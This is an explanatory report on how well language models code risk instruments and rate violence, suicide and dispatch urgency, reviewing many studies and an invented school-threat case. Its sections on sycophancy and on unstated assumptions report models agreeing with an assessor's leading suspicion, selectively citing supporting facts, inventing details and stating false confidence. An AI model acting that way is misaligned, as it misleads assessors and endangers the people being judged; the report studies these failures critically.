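Two coders who marked items at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Here are Acklin's marks on the ten background characteristics against the model's first set:

| | Model: present | Model: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acklin: present | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Acklin: absent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
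| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agreed on 8 of 10 items, or 80%. Acklin marked 40% of the items present and the model marked 60%. If both had handed out those marks at random, they would have agreed on "present" for 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of items and on "absent" for 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, which makes 48% in total. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) = 0.62

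Acklin and Kupper also agreed on 8 of 10 items. Each marked four items present, so chance agreement was slightly higher, at 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, and their kappa was (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. By the usual convention, the model's kappa of 0.62 with Acklin counts as "substantial" agreement and Kupper's 0.58 as only "moderate", even though the model and Kupper each differed from Acklin on exactly two items.

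With only ten items, a single mark can change kappa a lot, so numbers like these are not a sound basis for choosing between a model and a colleague. One more disagreement would have lowered the model's kappa to about 0.4. The model and Kupper differed on four items, which gave a kappa of 0.23.

### The same case five more times

Acklin and colleagues then ran the model five more times with the same guide, case and instructions. In two runs, its marks on the eight warning behaviours matched the two coders' exactly. The other three runs each differed from the coders on one behaviour. The model missed fixation in one, added identification in another and added last resort in the third. The perfect agreement in the main comparison was therefore partly luck.

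Under the TRAP-18's rule, the case would have gone to active management despite these differences, because leakage and a direct threat appeared in every run. But "last resort" means the person sees a need to act now, so adding it by mistake could make a case look much more urgent.

The model's marks for online dependence and criminal violence also varied between these runs, even though the wording stayed the same. Those are the two marks that changed after the rewording, so the new wording may not have been the cause. An agency that edits its instructions should run both versions many times before deciding that one is better.

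Acklin and colleagues had tried to prevent this variation by asking ChatGPT, in their message, to use a "temperature" of 0, a setting that makes a model's output less random. Asking in a message does not normally change the setting, and they acknowledge that the model may not have applied it.

Taking the most common mark from several runs would have removed all three stray marks on the warning behaviours, but not the model's more consistent errors. In all five runs, the model marked the failed attempt to join a group and the increasingly strident thinking as present, while both people had marked them absent.

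The case was also an odd one for the TRAP-18, which is for people with an ideological motive. The man had a severe paranoid psychosis and no ideology beyond some conspiracy theories. Meloy also earns income from the TRAP-18, so he has an interest in showing that it works well with new technology. The paper is framed as a case study that needs replication, which is the right way to read it.

A later prototype, described in *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, codes the TRAP-18, estimates a probability and drafts a formulation of the risk. Its coding of the warning behaviours also agreed closely with people's, but that is no reason to trust its probability estimate. Trusting the estimate would require data on how often people with each combination of codes go on to attack, and the TRAP-18 was never meant to predict attacks.

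### Higher ratings on the HCR-20

Shai Farber's pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared experts' overall risk ratings with those of language models. Three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience and a certificate in the HCR-20, rated ten synthetic cases from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rated the same cases. The experts' ratings averaged 2.8 and the models' averaged 3.4, with Claude's the highest at 3.6.

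The models also agreed with one another more closely than the experts did, scoring 0.79 to the experts' 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings.

The models and the experts gave different reasons. Across the ten cases, the average model cited earlier violence 7.3 times and the average expert 4.3 times. In one case, an expert noted that the patient's impulse control had improved over six months, while Claude treated the history of violence as a sign that it would recur. The models recommended intensive treatment more often than the experts did, and a gradual return to the community less often. Farber suggests that models cite past violence more because records state it plainly, whereas a growing wish to change is harder to put into words.

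According to a correction published in December 2025, the models never received the HCR-20 manual or any of its text. They were given the case descriptions and general instructions to act as a clinical criminologist. The study therefore compared trained users of the HCR-20 with models that were at most imitating what they had learned of it in training. Some of the published figures are also doubtful. The paper reports that 15% of the experts' 30 ratings were "low", but 15% of 30 is 4.5, which is not a whole number of ratings.

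### Why agreement is not accuracy

Farber's results don't show that the models were too harsh or that they were more reliable than the experts. The ten people were invented, so there are no outcomes to check the judgments against.

If three models all rate people by counting their earlier convictions, they will agree whether or not convictions predict violence. Real models may also produce similar ratings because their developers train them on similar text. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached their views separately.

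Higher ratings are just as hard to interpret. The models put 47% of their ratings in the top two levels, and the experts put 30% there. Suppose 20 out of 100 real people would become violent. A rater who puts 47 of the 100 in the top levels raises at least 27 false alarms, and one who puts 30 there raises at least 10. But the first rater might identify all 20 people who would become violent, while the second might identify only 12. Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether the models rated the risk too high or the experts rated it too low.

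*Convergent and predictive properties of three risk assessment instruments* tests the accuracy of risk ratings by comparing them with later offending. Researchers used old hospital records to rate 109 Canadian forensic patients on the HCR-20 and two other instruments. One of the other instruments ranked patients who offended violently above those who did not between 76% and 91% of the time, and the HCR-20 performed similarly.

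Researchers could give a language model the same kind of records, remove everything written after the assessment date, and have an answer within weeks. They would need to avoid cases that reached the news, because the model might have learned the outcome in training.

### Predicting new arrests

Researchers have already compared language models' predictions of recidivism with recorded outcomes. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) used the 1,000 Broward County defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo received the same short descriptions and question as the members of the public in that experiment.

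The models were no more accurate than the public. The best of them roughly matched COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. The defendants' records have been public since 2016, so the models may even have been trained on some of them.

All three models predicted more reoffending than occurred, whereas the rates predicted by COMPAS and the public were close to the true rate of 47.6%. The models' predictions matched the public's for 83% to 87% of defendants but matched COMPAS's for only 60% to 67%. Their predictions seem to resemble an untrained reader's, which is a weakness in a tool meant to assist professionals.

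Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Mallari and colleagues told the models to ignore race and other protected characteristics, Llama predicted far fewer new crimes and became less accurate. Adding a photograph, even a blank placeholder, also changed the predictions. But the prompts with photographs also told the models to act as a judge, which may explain some of that change.

Adding the COMPAS score to the description made the models more accurate and stopped them from overpredicting. An agency that already has a validated actuarial score should therefore consider what a language model adds to that score, instead of asking the model for a rating without it.

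### Suicide, partner violence and school threats

A model can also rate people too low with complete consistency. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 100 transcripts from a German crisis chat service for young people. Four trained psychologists marked 16 suicide risk factors in each transcript, and the open model Mixtral-8x7B did the same thousands of times under different instructions.

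When the model received only the scale's questions, at temperature 0, it put the same people in the high-risk group every time, but it found only about 5% of those the psychologists had put there. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised this to 48% but lowered the paper's agreement statistic for the high-risk group from 0.67 to 0.53. A buyer who saw only that statistic would have chosen the worse instructions, so it is important to ask for sensitivity as well.

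The model did best on concrete items. It almost always recognised that someone was hearing voices, but it agreed poorly with the psychologists about hopelessness. It was little better than chance at recognising social withdrawal, although the psychologists rarely disagreed about it. In one case it wrote that the patient had confirmed a suicide plan and then concluded that the patient had no current suicidal thoughts. Thomas and colleagues used a much weaker model than those now available, but the contrast between stated facts and inferences also appears in the TRAP-18 trial. ChatGPT-4o found the man's direct threat in every run, but its errors included misjudging changes in his thinking.

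Vowels and colleagues reported much better results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and turned the answers into short case descriptions. Both models identified the type of problem in every case. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own in 80% of the suicide cases, 88% of the partner violence cases and 83% of the substance misuse cases. Claude's match rate was two to four percentage points lower for each type of problem.

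These cases were easier than real files because each had one main problem and the researchers had used GPT-4 to help polish the text. The partner violence cases came from people describing abuse in their own relationships, so the models were rating the danger to those people. A threat assessor usually has to judge the partner, often from less complete information. People can also misjudge their own danger, particularly in an abusive relationship.

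The paper's kappas are puzzling because the one for GPT-4 on suicide is 0.84, higher than the raw agreement of 80%. An ordinary kappa can't exceed raw agreement because it corrects for chance agreement. Vowels and colleagues may have used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses. The raw percentages are safer to rely on.

*Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) compared ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini with 42 clinicians in assessing four fictional American veterans, using the veterans' health service's official table for judging suicide risk. On a scale from 1 to 9, the clinicians rated immediate risk at 8.7 for the most endangered veteran and 5.8 for the least. The models averaged 8.2 and 7.6 for the same two veterans. They ranked the two in the same order as the clinicians did, but only 0.6 points apart,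 which would make it hard to decide whom to see first.

ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four veterans in each of ten repetitions. That was defensible for the three whom the clinicians considered at high immediate risk. But a recommendation that never varies doesn't help a clinician decide who can safely go home.

The evidence on school threats comes from a doctoral dissertation by Riedman, who created a database of American school shootings. In *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, Riedman describes giving six language models the same six fictitious threats that 245 police officers had rated in an earlier study. The models' average severity ratings were within one point of the officers' averages, and the models' ratings varied less than the officers' did.

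The officers' average rating is an opinion about hypothetical threats, so agreement with it does not establish accuracy, although Riedman describes the result as approximating the accuracy of human assessments. Six scenarios are enough to detect only large differences, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that models and officers are equivalent. A one-point gap could also matter a great deal if a school calls the police at a rating of four and a parent at a rating of three.

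### Results from newer models

Newer models still tend to rate too high. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 synthetic psychiatric cases, some of which involved a risk of killing or harming others. Each model had to choose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours and immediate help.

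The models recognised 94% of the emergencies. Of their 786 errors, 763 were overestimates of urgency. They chose correctly in only 20% of the cases that called for an assessment within a week, which is worse than guessing at random among the four levels. In the 23 emergencies they missed, the models often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but saw no suicidal intent or current violence.

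Repeating the question gave almost the same answers, so the bias was stable. The models' stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes. They marked 96% of their answers as highly confident, including all 23 missed emergencies, so an assessor who checked only the answers marked as uncertain would have found none of those emergencies.

Some of the models' error may be correctable, because they mostly put the cases in a sensible order but set the thresholds for urgent care too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each model that improved accuracy without making it miss more emergencies, though they tested the corrections only on reworded versions of the same cases. The correct answers were also debatable, since any two clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time.

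Newer versions were not always more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 5 points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4. An agency therefore has to repeat its tests, and refit any correction, each time the vendor replaces the model.

Real interviews produced a similar pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that an agency can run on its own computers, using 678 partial interview transcripts. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly classified 93% of the people who met the criteria for high risk but only 58% of those who did not. In that sample, 79% of the people it flagged met the criteria. In a clinic where only one person in 20 met them, the model would be right about only about 10% of the people it flagged, assuming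 the same error rates.

Experts examined the 15 worst mismatches and found that in about half of them the model had mistaken ordinary experience, such as mistrust after being badly treated, for a symptom. Threat assessors meet many people with real grievances, so a model assisting them could often make the same error.

Zhu and colleagues also found that about 3% of the model's written summaries contained invented details that affected the scoring. Most were statements that a symptom was distressing or disrupted the person's life, taken from the scoring guide rather than the interview. A model coding the TRAP-18 could similarly present the wording of a definition as something the person did. Asking it to quote the file for every mark would make such errors easier to notice.

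Models and people may also make different errors. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews, each with 100 items to code. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro matched an expert panel on 72% of items, a higher rate than about 64% of the clinicians achieved. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while the models more often marked items as impossible to assess. Some of those markings were justified, because the models had only transcripts while the clinicians watched video.

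### When a model's codes are worth having

On present evidence, a model is best used as a second reader. If Kupper had coded the TRAP-18 case alone and then compared her marks with the model's first set, she would have found differences on four background characteristics. Acklin also disagreed with her on two of these, online dependence and lasting relationships, and the model's marks matched his. By Acklin's standard, the model was wrong on the other two. Rechecking those four items in the file would have led her to reconsider both of the marks that a senior colleague such as Acklin would have questioned.

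One case cannot show how often this would happen, but the study of simulated interviews provides similar evidence. When clinicians' codes were paired, 35.5% of the pairs disagreed. Letting the model decide produced more accurate codes than picking one clinician's code at random. In practice, two clinicians could also discuss the item, so the model is most useful to an assessor who has no colleague to ask.

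The assessor and the model, acting as a second reader, should code the case separately. Acklin and colleagues recommend that the assessor finish coding before running the model, since an assessor who sees the model's marks first may simply adopt them. Testing whether the two together do better than the assessor alone needs its own trial. This arrangement saves little time, because the assessor still does all the coding.

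An assessor can save hours only if the model codes the file first and the assessor then checks its marks. If checking each of the 18 marks against the file took five minutes, the whole check would take an hour and a half, half the time that Acklin needed. Checking only the marks of "present" would be faster but would miss every warning behaviour that the model had overlooked.

Riedman goes furthest, proposing that a model be the sole assessor in rural or poorly funded schools that have no trained expert. The alternative there is a head teacher working alone, who may never have handled a serious threat. A model that prompts for details of weapons, targets and recent losses could well do better. But schools without an expert are also the least able to recognise when a rating is too high or too low. It would be safer for the school to use the model to organise the facts and list what is missing,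 and then send the case to a specialist team elsewhere.

The case for letting a model propose the overall rating is weaker than the case for letting it code risk factors. An assessor can check a mark for a direct threat by reading one message, but no passage in the file shows whether a person is a 3 or a 4. This difficulty matters even more in court, where an expert who adopted a model's rating would have to defend it under questioning without being able to show how the model had weighed the facts. Hudon, who works at a forensic psychiatry institute in Montreal, accepts that language models can reduce paperwork under proper supervision, but stresses that forensic reports are expert evidence and differ fundamentally from routine clinical notes.

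## Reading thin, conflicting and ambiguous evidence

Threat assessors seldom get a file that settles whether someone poses a threat. They may have an angry message, a rumour and an old police log, but know nothing about the person's home life. Few researchers have tested how language models handle real files like this, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, content moderation and emergency calls.

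### Missing facts

When a file doesn't mention a gun, a reader can't tell whether anyone checked for one. A model may assume there is no gun, or fill the gap with whatever usually appears in similar texts.

Suppose 100 people's files don't mention guns, but 20 of those people own one. A model that marks guns "absent" in all 100 files will be wrong about those 20 people, and each error will make the person seem less dangerous.

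Instructions can encourage a model to treat missing information as evidence that a factor is absent. In the TRAP-18 trial, Acklin and colleagues let ChatGPT-4o mark factors "unknown" but also told it to mark unclear factors as absent. The model made 90 marks across five repeat runs and never used "unknown". The two human coders never used it either, so people may need the same reminder that a factor the file doesn't mention could still be present.

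Details that a model fills in can be harder to notice. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models received requests that lacked necessary details. In 41.1% of cases, the models answered by assuming the missing details without saying so. In a threat assessment, a model might read that a man has separated from his wife and write that he lives alone. This sounds plausible, and a reader could take it as evidence of isolation.

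*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models may recognise that a question lacks essential information and still answer it definitively. An assessor could therefore receive a sensible paragraph about the limits of the evidence, followed by a rating that doesn't reflect them.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Their success ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to almost zero on a medical set. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average.

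A second model may not catch the omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking AI-written clinical notes verify what is there but overlook missing information. A fixed list of questions makes gaps easier to see. For weapons, home life and recent losses, the model should have to write "found", "someone checked and found nothing" or "no sign that anyone checked", and cite a supporting passage for either of the first two.

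### Jokes, slang and dialect

"I'm going to kill him" may be a threat, a joke about a brother who ate the last biscuit, or a line from a song. The context needed to tell which is often outside the message. Without it, a model tends to interpret the words according to their most common use in its training text.

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) measured how much context helps models detect toxic comments. Four models classified 4,500 online comments, first alone and then with a short description of the video or post they belonged to. One comment read, "Why did they elect a sick person?" Every model missed the insult until the prompt included the context that the comment was about a politician who had struggled through an interview. Context raised the models' recall, the share of toxic comments they caught, by an average of 12 percentage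 points. GPT-4.1 missed 962 toxic comments without context and 708 with it.

Those figures concern missed insults, but context can also clear someone. For example, a teacher who had set the homework essay behind one of the school monitoring alerts would have recognised it immediately. *SarcasTraps* (2026) compares how well models detect hate speech in Turkish with and without sarcasm. An agency could build a similar test from closed cases, pairing real threats with jokes that use much the same words.

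Dialect causes a more predictable error. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 20 pairs of messages with identical content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. All 19 models labelled the African American English messages angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 labelled them toxic more often. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so models released since 2024 make this error too.

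Matched pairs cannot show which label was right, so Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had three African American speakers of the dialect set the standard for tweets that used it heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier that is older and simpler than a chatbot, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and 60% of those in the dialect. The false positive rate for GPT-based models was also more than twice as high in the dialect. In a TRAP-18 case, such an error could lead a model to mark a man's thinking and emotion as increasingly strident because he had switched to the dialect when he started writing to friends instead of officials.

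People who don't speak the dialect make similar mistakes. Dorn and colleagues found that swearing influenced the labels of outsiders and models more than those of speakers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people became less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. Giving a model that information might help too, but it might also bring in stereotypes about the writer. It is safer to show the original words to someone who knows how the writer's friends talk.

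### Answers that change with repetition or wording

A language model estimates a probability for each possible next word, and most systems choose among those words partly at random. If a file strongly favours "high risk", the model might give that answer a probability of 98%, and nearly every run will return it. If the probability is 52%, about half the runs will return a different answer. Rewording the question or reordering the documents changes the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the most likely answer when the evidence is close but not when it is clear.

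The TRAP-18 trial showed this kind of variation on one man's file. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave 11 models invented emergency calls and asked them to choose one of five priority levels for each. They varied the openings and endings of each call, using phrases that carry no information about the incident, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all." The ratings of some calls changed with these phrases, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

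A model's answers are less stable when the evidence is thin. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, requests with missing details were twice as likely as complete ones to get worse answers after a change of model or wording. An agency that tests its instructions only on complete cases will therefore overestimate how stable the model is on ordinary ones.

Newer models seem more consistent when someone repeats the same question, as in the psychiatric triage study by Weilnhammer and colleagues. A separate test is whether a model's decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question, and the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis now scores some models on this.

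An assessor can do much the same with a single file by running it several times with the documents in a different order. If the rating moves between "moderate" and "high", averaging the results would hide the fact that the evidence does not settle the matter. Human call-takers also vary substantially in how much risk they see in the same type of call, according to research that Guey and colleagues cite. But an agency can repeat the same test on a model as often as it likes, which it can't do with a call-taker who remembers the first call.

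### Confidence and guessing

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The model usually generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and the figure may have little relation to how often the model is right.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails* with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer in each question with "insufficient information". The table compares a 2024 model with its 2025 successor.

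| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 78% | 83% |
| Average stated confidence | 91% | 81% |
| Chose "insufficient information" once the right answer was gone | 38% | 19% |
| Average stated confidence on those questions | 86% | 69% |
| Wrong on those questions with high confidence | 43% | 19% |

GPT-5 was much better calibrated on the original questions, and its confidence fell further when no right answer was available. But it still chose a wrong answer four times out of five, more often than GPT-4o did. The test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained everything a doctor would need and "none of these" would have been a better description. Even so, a model that picks the least bad option from a list could do the same on a rating scale that has no box for "cannot say".

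Warnings had little effect. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues told the models that the information might be insufficient and that they should answer cautiously if uncertain, GPT-5's average confidence fell by about one percentage point and GPT-4o's by slightly more. An agency shouldn't assume that adding such a warning to its instructions solves the problem.

More recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly instead of declining when they don't know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November results for two OpenAI models. The other three results date from October, when the firm published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

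| Model and effort setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives about 2. Overall ability is a poor guide to how often a model guesses, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate in the table despite ranking second on the firm's general index.

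The best models have improved quickly on Artificial Analysis' combined score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. When the test launched, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*).

These questions test a model's recall of facts about the world, but an assessor needs to know whether it will read too much into a file. A model that declines to guess a date may still be too quick to label a vague post a threat. The triage study is closer to an assessor's work, and the models in it were highly confident even about the emergencies they missed. A buyer should therefore include some files that cannot support a rating in its own tests, and count how often the model rates them anyway.

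### Agreeing with the assessor's suspicion

An assessor who asks a model "Why is this man dangerous?" implies that he is. A model's tendency to go along with the user is usually called sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it to include cases where a leading question only hints at a view and the model treats that view as true. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer agreement.

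*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions from the user to a set of exercises, and every model it tested became less accurate. A plausible wrong explanation badly misled DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, even though they were among the best models without the suggestions.

Those exercises had right answers, so the errors were easy to detect. In a threat case, a model can mislead an assessor without writing anything false. Suppose four of the twelve relevant facts in a file fit the assessor's suspicion and the other eight are neutral or count against it. If the model lists only those four, an assessor who takes them as a fair sample will become more certain of the suspicion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would tend to become more confident in a wrong idea if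 a model kept supplying examples chosen to fit it.

People are prone to confirmation bias even without a model, as West Midlands Police were. A model can strengthen the bias by finding supporting facts in seconds, and the result looks like a second opinion. The bias can also lead people to underestimate a threat. If a tired head teacher asks, "This is just a joke, isn't it?", the model may give a well-written explanation of why it is.

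Acklin and colleagues suggest using the model to test competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence analysis. The assessor lists several explanations and asks the model what evidence would contradict each one. A quicker check is to ask the model about the same file twice, once for reasons to think the person will attack and once for reasons to think they won't. If the answers are equally persuasive, the persuasiveness comes from the writing, and the assessor should go back to the facts.

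### Race, religion, sex and age

The emergency-call experiment mainly tested whether personal details change a rating when the conduct stays the same. Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of calls. In the pairs about religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the pairs about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man. The pairs about sex had a man in one version and a woman in the other. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

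When violence was plainly under way, the details hardly mattered, moving the average rating by 0.015 of a level. For ambiguous calls the average shift was 0.207, or about 14 times as much. In 34 of the 198 combinations of model, language and ambiguous call, the rating moved by at least half a level. The direction depended on the story, as these English-language averages show:

| Call | Detail | Change in priority, in levels |
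|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station | He appears Muslim | +0.39 |
| A man with a backpack waits near a monument | He appears Muslim | −0.23 |
| A stranger follows the caller home | The caller is a woman instead of a man | +0.27 |
| A man follows the caller home | The caller describes him as Black | −0.22 |

An overall average would partly cancel these shifts and make the models look fairer than they are. A lower rating can also do harm, because a caller being followed by a Black man may wait longer for help. The effect also varied by model, and DeepSeek V3.2's average shift was about eight times Llama 4 Maverick's.

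Human dispatchers have the most trouble with the same kinds of calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 police calls, in which classifications were correct for 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others. That study did not measure bias, but it suggests that the model is least reliable on the calls dispatchers would most want help with.

Törnberg also tested names and found that 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call a person with a typically Black name aggressive, but the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points. The dialect experiment found a far larger difference of 15 points in perceived anger, though it used different texts. An agency that deletes names from files before a model reads them may therefore leave dialect, the stronger cue, in place. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found that models from ten institutions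 and countries associate African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive".

Evidence on age is much weaker. In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) asked models to respond to everyday conflicts as if they were people of different ages, races and places. The models gave violent responses a lower probability when playing 15-year-olds than when playing older people, the opposite of the pattern expected from criminology. But the study tested how models respond when playing teenagers, not how they assess them, and most of the models were small. Myers and Gao advised violence prevention programmes not to use language models to detect violence yet.

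An agency that tests for these effects should use ambiguous cases, because a test made up of clear ones, such as stabbings and hostage-takings, would probably show no bias.

### One post, one rumour and no information from home

In an invented case, a 16-year-old named Leon posts "friday everyone finally finds out what i can do" on Wednesday night. One classmate replies with a laughing face, and another asks whether to stay at home. On Thursday morning Ella's mother phones the school and says Ella heard from Amir that Leon "has a list". The school has not reached Leon's parents and knows nothing about his home.

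A member of staff asks a model how dangerous Leon is after his threat, and gets this:

> Risk: high (8/10, confidence 90%). Leon has announced an attack for Friday and has a list of targets. Two sources confirm the threat. He has no known access to weapons.

The model adopted the question's description of the post as a threat and turned "a list" into a list of targets. The second source is Ella's mother, who was passing on what Ella had heard from Amir and did not mention a threat. "No known access to weapons" is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody has asked about weapons.

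Even a fair risk rating would leave out most of what the school needs. A test item in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a 15-year-old who had a small knife and had asked in a note whether anyone would care if he disappeared. He had kept up his schoolwork and just invited classmates to a basketball game. His suicide risk was level 2 of 5 in the expert answer, but a counsellor who saw only that number would not know about the knife or the invitation.

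A better output for Leon would start by separating the facts:

| Status | Facts |
|---|---|
| Known | Leon wrote the post. Ella's mother reported a rumour that came from Amir. |
| Disputed | Whether the post is a threat. One classmate laughed and another seemed frightened. |
| Unknown | Whether the list exists and what is on it; what Leon is doing on Friday; whether he can get a weapon; how things are at home. |

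It would then set out rival readings, with evidence that would count against each:

| Reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Leon plans to hurt others | The list contains songs, and he is playing in a concert on Friday |
| Leon is boasting about a performance | He is not taking part in anything on Friday |
| Leon plans to harm himself | He talks openly about plans for the weekend, and people close to him have seen no signs of distress |

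None of these findings would be conclusive. A boy can play in a concert and still be planning to hurt someone, and people who intend to harm themselves may make plans for the weekend.

The most useful next question is one that the different readings would answer differently. Here the school should ask Amir what he saw, without suggesting that it was a list of names. Suppose the assessor starts with a 5% chance that Leon plans an attack. The table compares Amir's possible answers with a teacher's impression of Leon's mood, using invented probabilities:

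| Finding | Chance of it if Leon plans an attack | Chance of it if he does not | Chance of a plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir saw pupils' names | 60% | 2% | 61% |
| Amir saw song titles | 5% | 70% | 0.4% |
| The teacher says Leon seems angry | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The teacher says he does not | 40% | 70% | 3% |

Amir's answer could completely change the school's view, while the teacher's would barely change it. Nobody has real percentages for a case like this, and any that a model supplied would be guesses. But a team can rank its questions the same way without numbers, by asking whether a planned attack would lead to a different answer than a concert would.

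The output should also separate urgent steps from those that can wait. Friday is tomorrow, so someone should talk to Leon, reach his parents and ask about weapons today, whichever reading seems most likely. If nobody can reach the parents in time, access to weapons stays in the "unknown" row and the school has to plan for Friday on that basis.

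## Judging a case with the model's suggestion in view

An assessor who has seen the model's rating can no longer judge the case independently of it. The rating may save them from a mistake, but if it is wrong, it may lead them to give up a sound judgment. Agencies usually rely on the person in charge of the case to catch the model's errors, so they need to know how often professionals do so.

### Following an error and overlooking one

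When Acklin and colleagues ran ChatGPT-4o repeatedly on the same TRAP-18 case, it wrongly added "last resort" in one run and missed fixation in another. An assessor who accepted "last resort" would be following a wrong suggestion, which researchers call a commission error. It would be an omission error if the assessor checked every item marked "present" but didn't notice that fixation was missing.

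Omission errors are harder to avoid because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, explains that checking a list is a limited task with visible progress, while looking for what the list lacks is open-ended. Siddique estimates, without measurements, that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used detection software. They may have relaxed when the software marked nothing.

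Assessors are often right to accept a model's suggestion. If a model is right in 95 cases out of 100, a careful assessor should agree with it about 95 times. A high rate of agreement is therefore not evidence of automation bias, which occurs only if the assessor would have done better without the model.

### Measuring the correct judgments lost

Suppose assessors judge 100 cases and the model's suggestion is wrong in 20 of them. Working alone, the assessors would have judged 16 of those 20 correctly. With the suggestion in view, they judge only 8 correctly, half as many.

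| | Right without the suggestion | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 64 | 76 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 8 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 84 |

The general formula uses only the cases in which the model is wrong:

share of correct judgments lost = (right without the suggestion − right with it) ÷ right without the suggestion

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84% in this example, so the tool might be a success, but not if the eight lost cases were dangerous people whom the assessors would have recognised without it. An agency that looked only at the bottom row would not see those losses.

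An agency can find out what assessors would have done alone by giving the same cases to a separate, randomly chosen group who see no suggestion. It can also ask each assessor to record an answer before the suggestion appears. That shows who changed their mind, but people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. The result could therefore understate how much the suggestion influences assessors in an office where they see it first.

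In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They gave up a right answer in 17 (35%) of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the model was wrong. They took the model's advice in 110 (64%) of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and the model was right.

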